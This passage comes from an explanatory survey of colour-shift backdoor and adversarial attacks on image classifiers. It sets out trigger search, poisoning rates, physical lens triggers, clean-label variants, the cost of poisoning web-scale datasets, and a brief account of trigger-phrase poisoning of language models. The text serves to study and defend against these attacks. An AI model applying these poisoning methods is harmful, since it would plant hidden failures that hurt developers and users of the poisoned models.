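The network could also reduce the loss by memorising the five signs, and then the backdoor would fail on new ones. Memorising gets harder as the poisoned pictures become more numerous and varied. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so a 5% poisoning rate means 2,500 poisoned ones. They show frogs, ships and trucks, and the tint is all they have in common.

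The tint also has to be rare among ordinary pictures, because otherwise the two parts of the loss conflict. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) makes this an explicit goal of trigger design. Its triggers move pictures into regions where clean data are sparse, to protect the model's accuracy on ordinary images. A uniform colour shift, which the paper treats as an established kind of trigger, can only do this roughly, because a photograph taken at sunset may already have the colours of a tinted one.

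Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why the backdoored model still performs its main task well. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023), the supplement to their conference paper, attributes this to the small share of poisoned pictures. Their journal article attributes it to over-parameterisation, which means the network has more weights than its main task needs and can use the rest to learn a second task. Experiments by Abad and colleagues with small coloured squares as triggers fit the second explanation to some extent. Of the four networks they tested, VGG has the most neurons and generally learned the backdoor most easily, while AlexNet was the hardest to backdoor.

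AlexNet resisted the backdoor because of how it was trained as well as its size. Abad and colleagues started from pretrained networks and froze most of the layers, a common way to save computing time. When only its last layer was trained, AlexNet hardly learned the backdoor, and the success rate was close to 0%. It began to learn the backdoor when they trained all three of its final layers. They suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, plays a part. A poisoned data set may therefore have little effect on some victims who retrain only a small part of a network.

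### Choosing the shift before the victim's model exists

In CSBA, the colour space backdoor attack, the attacker has to choose the shift before the victim has trained anything, so there is no model to test it on. To judge a shift directly, the attacker would poison a data set with it, train a network to completion and measure the success rate. The search uses the same particle swarm as the adversarial attack, so judging every shift this way would take about 4,000 complete training runs.

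Jiang and colleagues replace each of these runs with a short one on a smaller surrogate network:

1. Apply the candidate shift to a share of the training pictures and label them with the target class.
2. Train the surrogate on the resulting set for five epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data.
3. Add up the surrogate's loss on the poisoned pictures. This is the backdoor loss, L_b = Σ −ln P_c(x ⊕ t), with the probabilities now coming from the surrogate.
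4. Add a penalty if the tinted pictures differ too much from the originals.
5. Move the swarm towards the shifts with the lowest totals and repeat.

The attacker then uses the best shift to make the poisoned set that the victim will download. Each component of a shift starts between 0 and 0.5, so at first every candidate raises all three numbers of a pixel. The penalty depends on the average similarity over all the poisoned pictures, so some pictures can fall outside the limits even when the average is within them. The adversarial attack instead checks each picture separately.

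Scoring candidates by early loss comes from neural architecture search, the automated design of networks, which also has to compare large numbers of candidates. Researchers in that field found that results from the first few epochs, on part of the data, reflect how well a design will eventually perform. The early loss only needs to put the candidates in roughly the right order, not predict the final success rate.

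Suppose two tints have average backdoor losses of 0.4 and 1.9 after five epochs. The surrogate then typically gives the target class a probability of about 0.67 for the first tint (e^−0.4) and 0.15 for the second (e^−1.9). It has learned the first tint quickly, and further training will probably strengthen the link. The surrogate might still learn the second tint later, in which case the search has rejected a usable shift, but this does the attacker little harm because one good shift is enough. A worse outcome would be choosing a shift that the surrogate learns easily but the victim's network does not.

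Jiang and colleagues tested for this on CIFAR-10 with four surrogates (AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) and three victims (VGG-16, ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet). The surrogates led to different shifts, but all twelve surrogate-victim pairs had success rates between 97.0% and 98.1%. The attacker evidently doesn't need to guess the victim's design. However, the experiment compares only the winning shifts, so it tests the whole search rather than the ranking by early loss. The task is also easy, since even randomly chosen shifts succeeded on 84% to 92% of pictures.

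Other search methods did about as well as the swarm, whose main advantage was speed. A grid search, which tries regularly spaced shifts, did better on three of the four image datasets, though by less than two percentage points.

### Success rates without any defence

Jiang and colleagues used the first class in each data set as the target and poisoned 5% of the training pictures. They obtained these results, in per cent:

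| Pictures | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with LUV backdoor | Success rate in LUV | Success rates in the other five colour spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05 | 89.77 | 97.55 | 90.32 to 99.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.86 | 65.86 | 96.27 | 82.95 to 97.84 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93.33 | 93.36 | 99.70 | 96.04 to 99.34 |
| ImageNet | 70.86 | 69.11 | 98.16 | 91.02 to 98.08 |

In a backdoored model, a single tint sends nearly every picture to the attacker's chosen class. Against clean models, the two-number colour shift of 2018 reached the chosen class in 35% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on ImageNet, even with a separate search for each picture. Having more classes hardly affects the backdoor, because the network still has to learn only one new rule.

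The loss in accuracy is negligible on traffic signs and small on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it is 1.75 points, or 2.56 when measured against the slightly higher clean accuracy in the conference paper. The larger loss on ImageNet may be due to the size of the target class. If 1,000 classes are equally common, each makes up 0.1% of the pictures, so at a poisoning rate of 5% the poisoned pictures outnumber the real members of the target class by about fifty to one, whereas in CIFAR-10 the real members outnumber the poisoned pictures by two to one.

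Success varied more between colour spaces than it did for the adversarial attack. LUV and XYZ had the highest averages, at 97.9%, and YCbCr the lowest, at 92.6%, so the figures for LUV are somewhat better than those for a typical colour space. But part of the variation can't be due to the colour spaces themselves. YCbCr, which JPEG files use, stores brightness and two colour differences, and a computer calculates it from RGB with a fixed matrix A and a constant b:

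p_YCbCr = A p_RGB + b

Adding t in YCbCr is therefore the same as adding A⁻¹t in RGB, so apart from clipping, the two spaces allow the same uniform shifts. The success rate on CIFAR-100 was nevertheless 92.8% in RGB and 83.0% in YCbCr. The gap must come from the search, which starts in a different region and measures distance differently in each space, or from chance variation between training runs. Jiang and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no measure of spread, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference.

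It is also unclear which networks produced the figures. In the conference paper, Jiang and colleagues pair CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34 and the traffic signs with VGG16. In the journal article, they swap the two networks, yet all the backdoor results are the same to two decimal places, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong. The choice of victim network made little difference in the CIFAR-10 test, so this probably doesn't affect the main result.

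The attack also works on greyscale pictures, where each pixel has only a brightness value and the trigger is a small uniform change in that value. The trigger has to make poisoned pictures consistently different from ordinary ones, and this change is enough. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* reports success rates of 99.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 99.6% on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

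### What the network responds to

Jiang and colleagues argue that the backdoored model has learned the tint, because LIME marks the whole of a tinted picture in their illustration. LIME makes many altered copies of one picture, usually by hiding different regions, and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple model to those predictions to give each region a weight.

A trigger that is present everywhere should produce high weights across the whole picture, and such weights are evidence against a backdoor that depends on one corner. However, LIME assigns weights to regions, so it can't separate colour from other features of the same region, such as texture. The illustration also compares only one ordinary picture with one tinted one.

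Grad-CAM, a second technique, gives a different result. It uses the gradients of a class's score to find the parts of the last convolutional layer that contribute most to that score, and draws them as a heatmap over the picture. In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues found that the heatmaps for tinted and ordinary pictures look alike, with both concentrated in the centre. They present this as a failure of Grad-CAM to find the trigger and do not discuss why it differs from the LIME result. Both results can be correct because the techniques measure different things. When LIME hides a region, it also removes the tint there, so it can mark the background even if the strongest activations remain in the centre.

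Jiang and colleagues tested defences by adding a random second colour shift to tinted pictures. They found that the attack failed only when the second shift went in the opposite direction and cancelled the first. This test is more direct than the LIME picture and gives better evidence that the model responds to the shift itself.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, examines two ResNet101 networks trained to recognise traffic signs, with a related trigger, an Instagram-style photo filter called Kelvin. Filtered pictures produced fewer distinct patterns of activation than ordinary ones, and the difference was already visible in the first layers. The report attributes this to the filter making the colours in a picture more alike. A clean network would probably show a similar change in its first layers, since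 the filtered pictures themselves are less varied. The finding shows that later layers receive a clear sign of the filter, but not how they turn it into the wrong label.

### Filters, lighting and colour depth

A uniform shift is one of several colour changes that can serve as a trigger. The table shows, with invented settings, what four of them do to a dark grey pixel and to the brown pixel from the earlier example:

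| Trigger | Dark grey (0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | Brown (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift: add (0.05, −0.03, 0.08) | (0.15, 0.07, 0.18) | (0.65, 0.37, 0.28) |
| Black-and-white filter | (0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.44) |
| Change of lighting: multiply by (1.10, 0.95, 1.10) | (0.11, 0.095, 0.11) | (0.66, 0.38, 0.22) |
| Colour depth: round to 5 bits | (0.097, 0.097, 0.097) | (0.613, 0.387, 0.194) |

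Photo filters are the oldest of these triggers. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists five that attackers use: Gotham (black and white), Nashville (pastel and slightly pink), Kelvin (very saturated, with a sepia tone), Lomo and Toaster. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* classes such filters as simple triggers, along with solid-colour patches. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) treats them as more complicated than patches, because a filter alters the whole image and the size of the change depends on the original pixels. The black-and-white filter, for example, leaves a grey pixel unchanged but removes all colour from a brown one.

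A fixed filter needs no search, and without defences it works about as well as an optimised shift. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, a filter backdoor succeeded on 99.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 98.8% of CIFAR-100 pictures, against 97.6% and 96.3% for their optimised shift. The two kinds of backdoored model were almost equally accurate. On traffic signs, the optimised shift did slightly better, at 99.7% against 99.2%. The case for searching therefore depends on how well the trigger survives defences such as image compression. Some of a filter's success may also come from the filter itself rather than from poisoning, since *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* notes that filters change the labels that even clean models give to some pictures.

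An attacker can also optimise the filter. In *Kaleidoscope*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2023) use operations on the red, green and blue channels as the trigger and generate the filter with an algorithm that depends on the model under attack. Two extra loss terms keep the filtered images natural and limit distortion. The attack resembles CSBA, from the same year, but CSBA searches for a shift that a stand-in network learns quickly and assumes no knowledge of the victim's model. Gong and colleagues report high success rates on four image datasets, and more than 84% in physical tests with different lighting and camera angles.

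Vrsnak, Sabolic and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Color Constancy-Based Backdoor Attacks*, imitate a change in the light instead. Colour constancy is the ability to see an object as the same colour under different lamps, and cameras approximate it by correcting the colours of a photograph. The von Kries model, a standard method for this, multiplies each colour channel by its own factor:

p′ = (k₁p₁, k₂p₂, k₃p₃)

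The trigger uses the same formula to add a false colour cast. Bright areas change more than dark ones, and black stays black, whereas a uniform shift can turn it slightly purple. Real coloured light behaves roughly this way, so an attacker can reproduce the trigger with a lamp. Vrsnak and colleagues found that artificially coloured training pictures planted a backdoor that real scenes could activate. They also expect the multiplication to make the trigger harder for defences to detect. But because the trigger resembles ordinary lighting, a lamp or an evening sky with the same cast could set off the backdoor by accident and expose it.

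All these triggers can change colours visibly. Wang, Zhai and Ma, in *BppAttack*, wanted a change too small to see, so they reduced the number of brightness levels in each channel. A normal image has 8 bits per channel, or 256 levels, and theirs has 5 bits, or 32 levels. The attack replaces each value x, on a scale from 0 to 255, by the nearest level that remains:

T(x) = round(31x / 255) × 255 / 31

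A value of 150 becomes 148, and 105 becomes 107. No value moves by more than about 4, but some go up and others down, so the change differs from picture to picture. The attack then applies dithering, which passes each rounding error on to neighbouring pixels and hides the bands that using fewer levels can cause.

Such a small change is hard for a network to learn. Wang and colleagues found that training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss had trouble converging, so they used contrastive learning, which brings the internal representations of pictures with the same label closer together and moves the others apart. They also included adversarial examples that push the model towards the target class, and trained it not to treat those changes as the trigger. The model then responds specifically to reduced colour depth rather than to small disturbances in general.

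The method succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures and nearly 100% of traffic signs, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points. But the attacker has to control the whole training process, because a change that nobody can see needs special training. CSBA uses a visible tint that doesn't need special training, so it only requires the victim to download a data set.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to respond to the trigger by giving the label that follows the correct one in the list, which requires recognising both the trigger and the object. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, this succeeded on 78.7% of pictures, close to a clean model's accuracy of 79.1%. Classification accuracy was the limiting factor, rather than the trigger, because a model that mistakes the original class will usually also give the wrong next label.

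### Coloured patches and accessories

A colour change can also be confined to one object or region. The attacker then has to get the trigger's position and shape right as well as its colour.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) uses nearly the same arithmetic as a uniform RGB shift but applies it only to a patch. The trigger adds 40 to the patch's red, green and blue values, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker wants to make a driving policy, a model that learns to control a vehicle by imitating recorded driving, accelerate. With a poisoning rate of 5%, the model accelerated in 88.1% of the scenes with the patch. Whole-image shifts did better at the same poisoning rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of colour space and data set above, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

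The colour of a patch has to match between training and use. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes an experiment with a grey patch that had a pixel value of 128 during training. Changing that value at test time, with the patch left in place, changed the attack's success rate. The success rate also depended on the patch's position, which is not an issue for a trigger that covers the whole picture.

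The best colour for a trigger depends on what surrounds it. Abad and colleagues tried black, white and green squares and found that no colour was best for every model and data set. On MNIST, black squares in the corners had little effect because the background is already black, while white ones worked. On CIFAR-10, changing a small corner square from black to white raised the success rate against GoogLeNet from about 10% to almost 90%.

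Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, varied the colour of an object that people might wear. They studied federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. Two of the ten participants were attackers. The model classified the hair in CelebA photographs as black, blond, brown or grey. Each attacker used an image editing model to add a mask or sunglasses to 300 pictures, then labelled those pictures with the wrong hair colour. In each comparison, only the colour of the accessory was meant to differ.

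Without any defence, the success rates were as follows, in per cent, with standard deviations:

| Accessory | True hair colour → target | Black accessory | White accessory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black → blond | 84.7 ± 11.1 | 91.7 ± 2.1 |
| Mask | Blond → black | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 4.2 |
| Sunglasses | Black → blond | 87.9 ± 4.4 | 94.1 ± 2.3 |
| Sunglasses | Blond → black | 96.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 |

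White accessories worked better when the target was blond hair, and black ones when it was black hair. The differences range from 3.6 to 8.6 points. The 3.6-point difference is uncertain because results with the black mask varied so much between runs. But the direction was the same in all four comparisons, and in four more with a stronger attack and a server that filtered out suspicious updates.

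Herath and colleagues conclude that a trigger works better when its colour is close to that of the target class. In this task the classes are colours, so a white mask might push even an unpoisoned model towards "blond". Neither set of results includes a clean model's predictions on the edited faces, which would have separated that effect from the backdoor's. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to classes such as "frog" or "speed limit", which have no single colour to match.

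## What does each attack require from the attacker?

Both attacks require the attacker to tint the picture that the classifier sees. Beyond that, the adversarial attacker only has to be able to query the finished model. The backdoor attacker has to get poisoned examples into the training set before the model exists, but then needs no queries and can use the same shift on every picture. The table compares the two attacks as Jiang and colleagues ran them in their journal article:

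| Requirement | Adversarial attack (CSAA) | Backdoor attack (CSBA) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | None | Supplies 3% to 5% of the examples |
| Control of labels | None | Gives the poisoned examples the target label |
| Knowledge of the victim's model | Only the class probabilities it returns | None |
| Queries to the victim's model | Up to 4,000 per picture | None |
| Work in advance | None | One search of 1.8 to 3.8 hours |
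| Work per picture | A new search of 3 to 8 minutes | Adding the fixed shift |
| Control of the input at the moment of attack | Yes | Yes |
| What ends the threat | No access to the model, or a model that resists colour shifts | Retraining without the poisoned examples |

A developer can remove a backdoor by finding the poisoned examples and training a new model without them. The trigger then becomes an ordinary tint, which may still cause some errors, but the attacker no longer chooses which. Adversarial colour shifts work on clean models, so the developer has nothing planted to remove. The model's owner can stop CSAA by hiding the probabilities, but the 2018 random search needs only labels, and a transfer attack needs only one submission.

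The backdoor attacker cannot adjust the colour shift after releasing the poisoned data, and has to test tinted images on a trained model to find out whether the backdoor works.

### How many queries does the adversarial attack need?

The query budget of CSAA is the number of particles in the swarm multiplied by the number of rounds. Jiang and colleagues varied both on CIFAR-10:

| Particles | Rounds | Queries per picture | Success rate (%) |
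|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 86.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 90.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 92.1 |
| 150 | 20 | 3,000 | 93.3 |
| 200 | 15 | 3,000 | 95.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 97.6 |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 98.8 |
| 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 99.0 |

The first 1,000 queries produce most of the effect, and the next 3,000 add 11 points. For the same number of queries, a larger swarm with fewer rounds did better each time, though by at most about two points. With only three numbers to search over, a broad initial search seems to help more than long refinement.

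The published algorithm completes every round because it searches for the most effective shift within the budget. An attacker who only wants a wrong label can often stop sooner, and Jiang and colleagues note that a successful attack doesn't always need 4,000 queries.

An attack that gets more information from the victim model does not always do better. With 1,000 queries, CSAA did worse than the 2018 label-only search by Hosseini and Poovendran, which succeeded about 94% of the time within the same limit. The two attacks were tested on different networks and under different rules. The label-only search may use any hue, while CSAA has to keep the tinted picture similar to the original.

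Jiang and colleagues consider 4,000 queries acceptable in practice, but whether they are depends on where the model runs. An attacker who owns a device with the same classifier may be able to query it privately, while an online service can charge for each query and may detect thousands of tinted copies of one photograph.

### When does the backdoor search pay off?

The adversarial attacker pays for a search with every new picture, and the backdoor attacker pays once. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues report 3.17 minutes for CSAA and 1.79 hours for CSBA. The costs are equal after n pictures, where

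3.17n = 1.79 × 60, so n ≈ 33.9

From the 34th picture on, the backdoor search is the cheaper one. The other collections give similar results:

| Pictures | CSAA search (minutes) | CSBA search (hours) | Backdoor search cheaper from picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 1.79 | 34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.54 | 3.71 | 41 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 3.33 | 1.81 | 33 |
| ImageNet | 7.96 | 3.79 | 29 |

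This calculation assumes that the 3.17 minutes are per picture, which Jiang and colleagues do not state. The assumption is reasonable because 4,000 queries per picture would then mean about 21 queries a second, whereas covering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures in the same time would mean about 210,000 queries a second.

The 1.79 hours for the backdoor search is harder to explain. If the swarm tests 4,000 candidate shifts, a surrogate network has to train for five epochs in the 1.6 seconds available for each. The search probably used a small part of the training set, or fewer candidates than the stated settings imply, so the break-even point is only a rough guide.

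An attacker can also skip the search for a backdoor trigger, since randomly chosen colour shifts still made triggers that worked on most pictures. Computing time is therefore unlikely to decide which attack someone chooses. An attacker with one photograph to disguise has little reason to poison a data set, and one who can't reach the training data can only use the single-image attack.

### Does the search method separate the two attacks?

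The 2018 random search and CSAA are adversarial attacks that don't use gradients, and neither does the earlier genetic-algorithm attack that Hu and Shi (2022) describe in *Adversarial Color Film*. All three are exceptions to the contrast that Jiang and colleagues drew in 2023 between gradient-based adversarial attacks and their own gradient-free backdoor.

An attacker needs access to the victim's weights to use its gradients, whether or not the attacker also poisons the training data. The threat model determines where the search gets its feedback, which is from the victim in CSAA and from a surrogate in CSBA.

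### Why are the two success rates not comparable?

On CIFAR-10, CSAA in RGB has a success rate of 97.64% and CSBA in LUV has a success rate of 97.55%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first counts any wrong label as a success and the second counts only the target class. Producing a particular label can be much harder, as it was for the 2018 random search.

The two measures also have different baselines. Jiang and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 10% of test pictures, so an attack that did nothing would score 10% by the CSAA measure. It would score about 1% by the CSBA measure if the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives 29% and 0.03%.

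A picture wrongly classified as the target class also has a wrong label, so CSBA would score at least 97.55% by the CSAA measure. But CSAA's rate for a chosen class could be far below 97.64%, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure it. To do so, they would have to make the swarm raise the probability of the chosen class instead of lowering that of the correct one.

### Can an attacker tint what a camera sees?

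An attacker can change a picture's colours before uploading it to a website. Attacking a car's camera is harder, because the attacker has to tint the lens, the light or the object being filmed.

Jiang and colleagues tested both attacks on a real stop sign. For the backdoor they used three coloured filter lenses, which produced the target class in 96.27%, 98.65% and 98.06% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary pictures, taken without a lens, ranged from 92.1% to 93.0% across the three tests. A single model would have had the same accuracy each time, so they probably trained a separate backdoored model for each lens. If so, the attacker can buy a lens first and then poison the training data to match it.

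The adversarial attacker has to work in the opposite order, first searching for a colour shift and then finding a lens that matches it. Trying thousands of lenses in front of the camera is impractical, so Jiang and colleagues ran the search digitally and simulated a lens with the resulting colour. The success rate fell from 99.57% in the digital test to 90.21%. They suggest that the camera and transmission degraded the image. A real lens might do worse, because it absorbs light and can't by itself make a colour channel brighter.

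Hu and Shi attack a clean model, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with physical colour films. They describe each film by its red, green and blue values and one of four strengths, which allows about 67 million films. Their genetic algorithm searches for a film that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. To find colours that survive printing and photography, it averages that confidence over simulated changes in brightness, position and colour. They then print the film and hold it in front of a phone camera.

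In the digital test, the films fooled the model on 95.9% of 1,000 photographs that it had classified correctly. Real films succeeded in 21 of 26 cases indoors (80.8%) and 91 of 105 outdoors (86.7%). The success rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower in the physical tests than in the digital one, compared with a drop of 9 points for CSAA. The samples are small, but they show that a clean model can fail behind a real film. The evidence that backdoors work better through a lens comes from a single stop sign.

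Both attacks also require access to the camera. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which proposes a fluorescent patch for traffic signs, calls this assumption unrealistic for film attacks. A lens tints everything in view, so with a backdoor the car would read nearly every sign as the target class until someone removed the lens. A film made for one stop sign, by contrast, has no predictable effect on the next sign.

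Other physical backdoors put the trigger on the object, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the car. *LaserGuider* (2024) uses a laser because most earlier triggers of this kind require the attacker to stand close to the object and have time to attach and remove something. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on the sign so that the attacker can choose when the trigger appears. Both triggers change only part of the scene, so neither is a uniform colour shift, but they show how much planning it can take to present a trigger after the poisoning has succeeded.

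### How realistic is access to the training data?

An attacker who publishes a whole data set can poison as much of it as they like, but it is hard to persuade developers to use it without their noticing the poisoning. An attacker who can only contribute to someone else's data set has to spend money or effort on each poisoned example.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated the cost of poisoning training data by buying expired web domains. Many large image data sets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can put new pictures at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% across the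 ten data sets they examined.

CSBA used at least 3%, which is about four times the largest of those shares and 150 times the smallest. The attacker also can't edit the captions, but can choose domains by their captions. Someone who controls an address with the caption "speed limit sign" can put a tinted stop sign there, and the developer then downloads a poisoned example with the label already in place.

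Carlini and colleagues propose that the publisher of a list store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, for each picture. A developer can then reject any picture that has changed, though this also excludes pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. Six of the ten data sets adopted the check. The researchers knew of no attack that had poisoned such a collection, so their prices show only what was possible in 2023.

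An attacker can also distribute a model instead of data. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data poisoning from outsourced training, where the attacker controls the whole training process. It cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties. An attacker who supplies the weights is not limited by the poisoning rate and can also use very faint colour triggers, which are impractical for a data provider because they need special training.

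### How many poisoned examples are enough?

Jiang and colleagues tested four poisoning rates. Each cell gives the success rate of the backdoor followed by the accuracy on ordinary pictures, in per cent:

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 93.8 / 89.9 | 93.3 / 66.5 | 95.0 / 93.2 | 96.4 / 70.3 |
| 5% | 97.6 / 89.8 | 96.3 / 65.9 | 99.7 / 93.4 | 98.2 / 69.1 |
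| 8% | 98.5 / 89.5 | 98.5 / 65.8 | 99.4 / 91.6 | 99.0 / 68.8 |
| 10% | 99.0 / 87.6 | 98.8 / 64.0 | 99.9 / 87.6 | 99.2 / 66.5 |

Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% increases the success rate by less than three points in every case, but it lowers accuracy on traffic signs by almost six points, which a developer might notice. Rates of 3% and 5% correspond to 1,500 and 2,500 pictures on CIFAR-10, and to roughly 38,000 and 64,000 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures. The table includes no rate below 3%, so it doesn't show how few pictures would be enough.

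Results from language models suggest that the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

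If colour backdoors behaved the same, the 1,500 pictures that were enough on CIFAR-10 might also be enough on ImageNet, where they would make up about 0.12% of the training set. For some of the data sets that Carlini and colleagues examined, an attacker could buy that share for under $1,000.

Research on image models gives some support to the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) tests poisoning of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. When the attacker wanted to change the model's answer for one particular picture, the effect levelled off at 35 poisoned examples. At a fixed poisoning rate, attacks became more successful as the data set grew, until they reached a plateau.

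Other studies found that a low poisoning rate is not enough in every setting. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), none of three image triggers worked at all at a rate of 0.1% in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), several image triggers did poorly in LLaVA at 1% but worked reliably at about 5%. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that, for a system that locates objects in video, the success rate levels off at poisoning rates above 0.9%. These results are consistent with the idea that the number of poisoned images matters rather than the percentage, because 0.1% of a small training set may be only a handful of pictures.

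*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor certain simple models and neural networks, even if the attacker doesn't know the rest of the training data. The proof does not cover whether a defender would notice the example.

A colour-shift trigger may need more training examples than a trigger phrase, because sunsets and coloured lamps also tint ordinary photographs, whereas an attacker can choose a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text. The network therefore has to learn how strong a tint must be to trigger the target label, and a few examples may not be enough.

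A backdoor can also fade with further training. Souly and colleagues planted one that switched a language model's output from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A developer who keeps training on clean data may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there, though colour triggers in image classifiers may behave differently.

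### Can the attacker manage with only the pictures or only the labels?

CSBA needs control of both the training images and their labels. A tinted stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who checks it, so some attackers use a clean-label attack, which leaves all the labels correct and alters only images that already belong to the target class.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that just adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures is ineffective. This is because learning the trigger barely reduces the loss. A network that recognises a speed limit sign by its shape might give the correct label a probability of 0.95, which leaves a loss of 0.05, so learning the tint can reduce the loss by at most 0.05. In the earlier example, each tinted stop sign with the wrong label had a loss of 3.00, so learning the tint could reduce it far more. A clean-label attacker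 therefore has to use pictures that are hard to classify without the trigger, or make them hard by altering them further.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, tested this with a variant of BppAttack's colour trigger that reduces the number of brightness levels. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, which is 500 pictures or a tenth of the target class. The success rate was about 1% when they chose the pictures at random and up to 84% when they chose hard ones.

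To find the hard pictures, Wu and colleagues train a network and count how often its prediction for each picture switches from the right label to a wrong one. They also consider which wrong classes it chooses. The attacker no longer needs to control the labels, but has to obtain pictures of the target class and train a network in advance. Even then, the success rate is lower than the 94% that CSBA reached with 3% poisoning and false labels, although the triggers and poisoning rates differ too much for an exact comparison.

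In the opposite case, a company collects its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them. The attacker can't tint the training pictures but can give false labels to those that already share some feature. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses as this feature a weighted sum of the pixel values in a 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner. The attacker sorts the training pictures by this sum and gives the top 5% the target label.

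At the moment of attack, the attacker can either alter the corner of a picture to raise its score, which succeeded on 48% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a ResNet20, or use a picture that already has a high score, which succeeded on 90%. The second option is an exception to the rule that the attacker has to alter the input. The same method could in principle work with colour if the attacker relabelled the photographs with the warmest cast and later either used other warm photographs or added a warm tint to cold ones.

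Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, did much better when the attacker applies the trigger at the moment of attack. They reached a success rate of 99.4% by changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 (1,000 labels). Their method builds on trajectory matching, a technique for finding training data that moves a network's weights along a chosen path. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for CSBA at a poisoning rate of 5%.

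False labels on unaltered pictures teach the network mistakes about ordinary images, so it should be expected to lose some accuracy. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this loss to less than one percentage point. The method uses a generative network to find natural features that are easy to distinguish from the rest of the data, so the victim's model can learn the backdoor from very few false labels.

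## Can one colour shift fool a clean model on many images, and can a trigger vary with the image?

Jiang and colleagues contrast an image-specific shift against a clean model with an image-agnostic shift against a backdoored one. This combines two separate questions: whether anyone has tampered with the model, and whether the attacker uses one fixed change or a different one for each image. The survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, treats "image-specific" and "universal" as opposites, yet both terms there describe attacks on clean models. The two questions give four combinations, and real attacks exist for all of them:

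| | One fixed change for every image | A change that depends on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Universal adversarial perturbations; in colour, a fixed purple light or film | CSAA, the 2018 random search and most other adversarial attacks |
| Backdoored model | CSBA and photo filters | Input-aware and sample-specific triggers; in colour, only approximate cases |

A single tint that fools a model on many images is therefore not proof of a backdoor.

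### Universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one pattern v that changes a clean classifier's label on most images. For a randomly chosen image x and a classifier f, they require

P[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with every component of v between −ξ and ξ

where δ is the share of images that the attacker can afford to miss and ξ limits the size of the change. They set ξ to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which makes the pattern almost invisible. The search builds v from a set of sample images:

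1. Start with v = 0.
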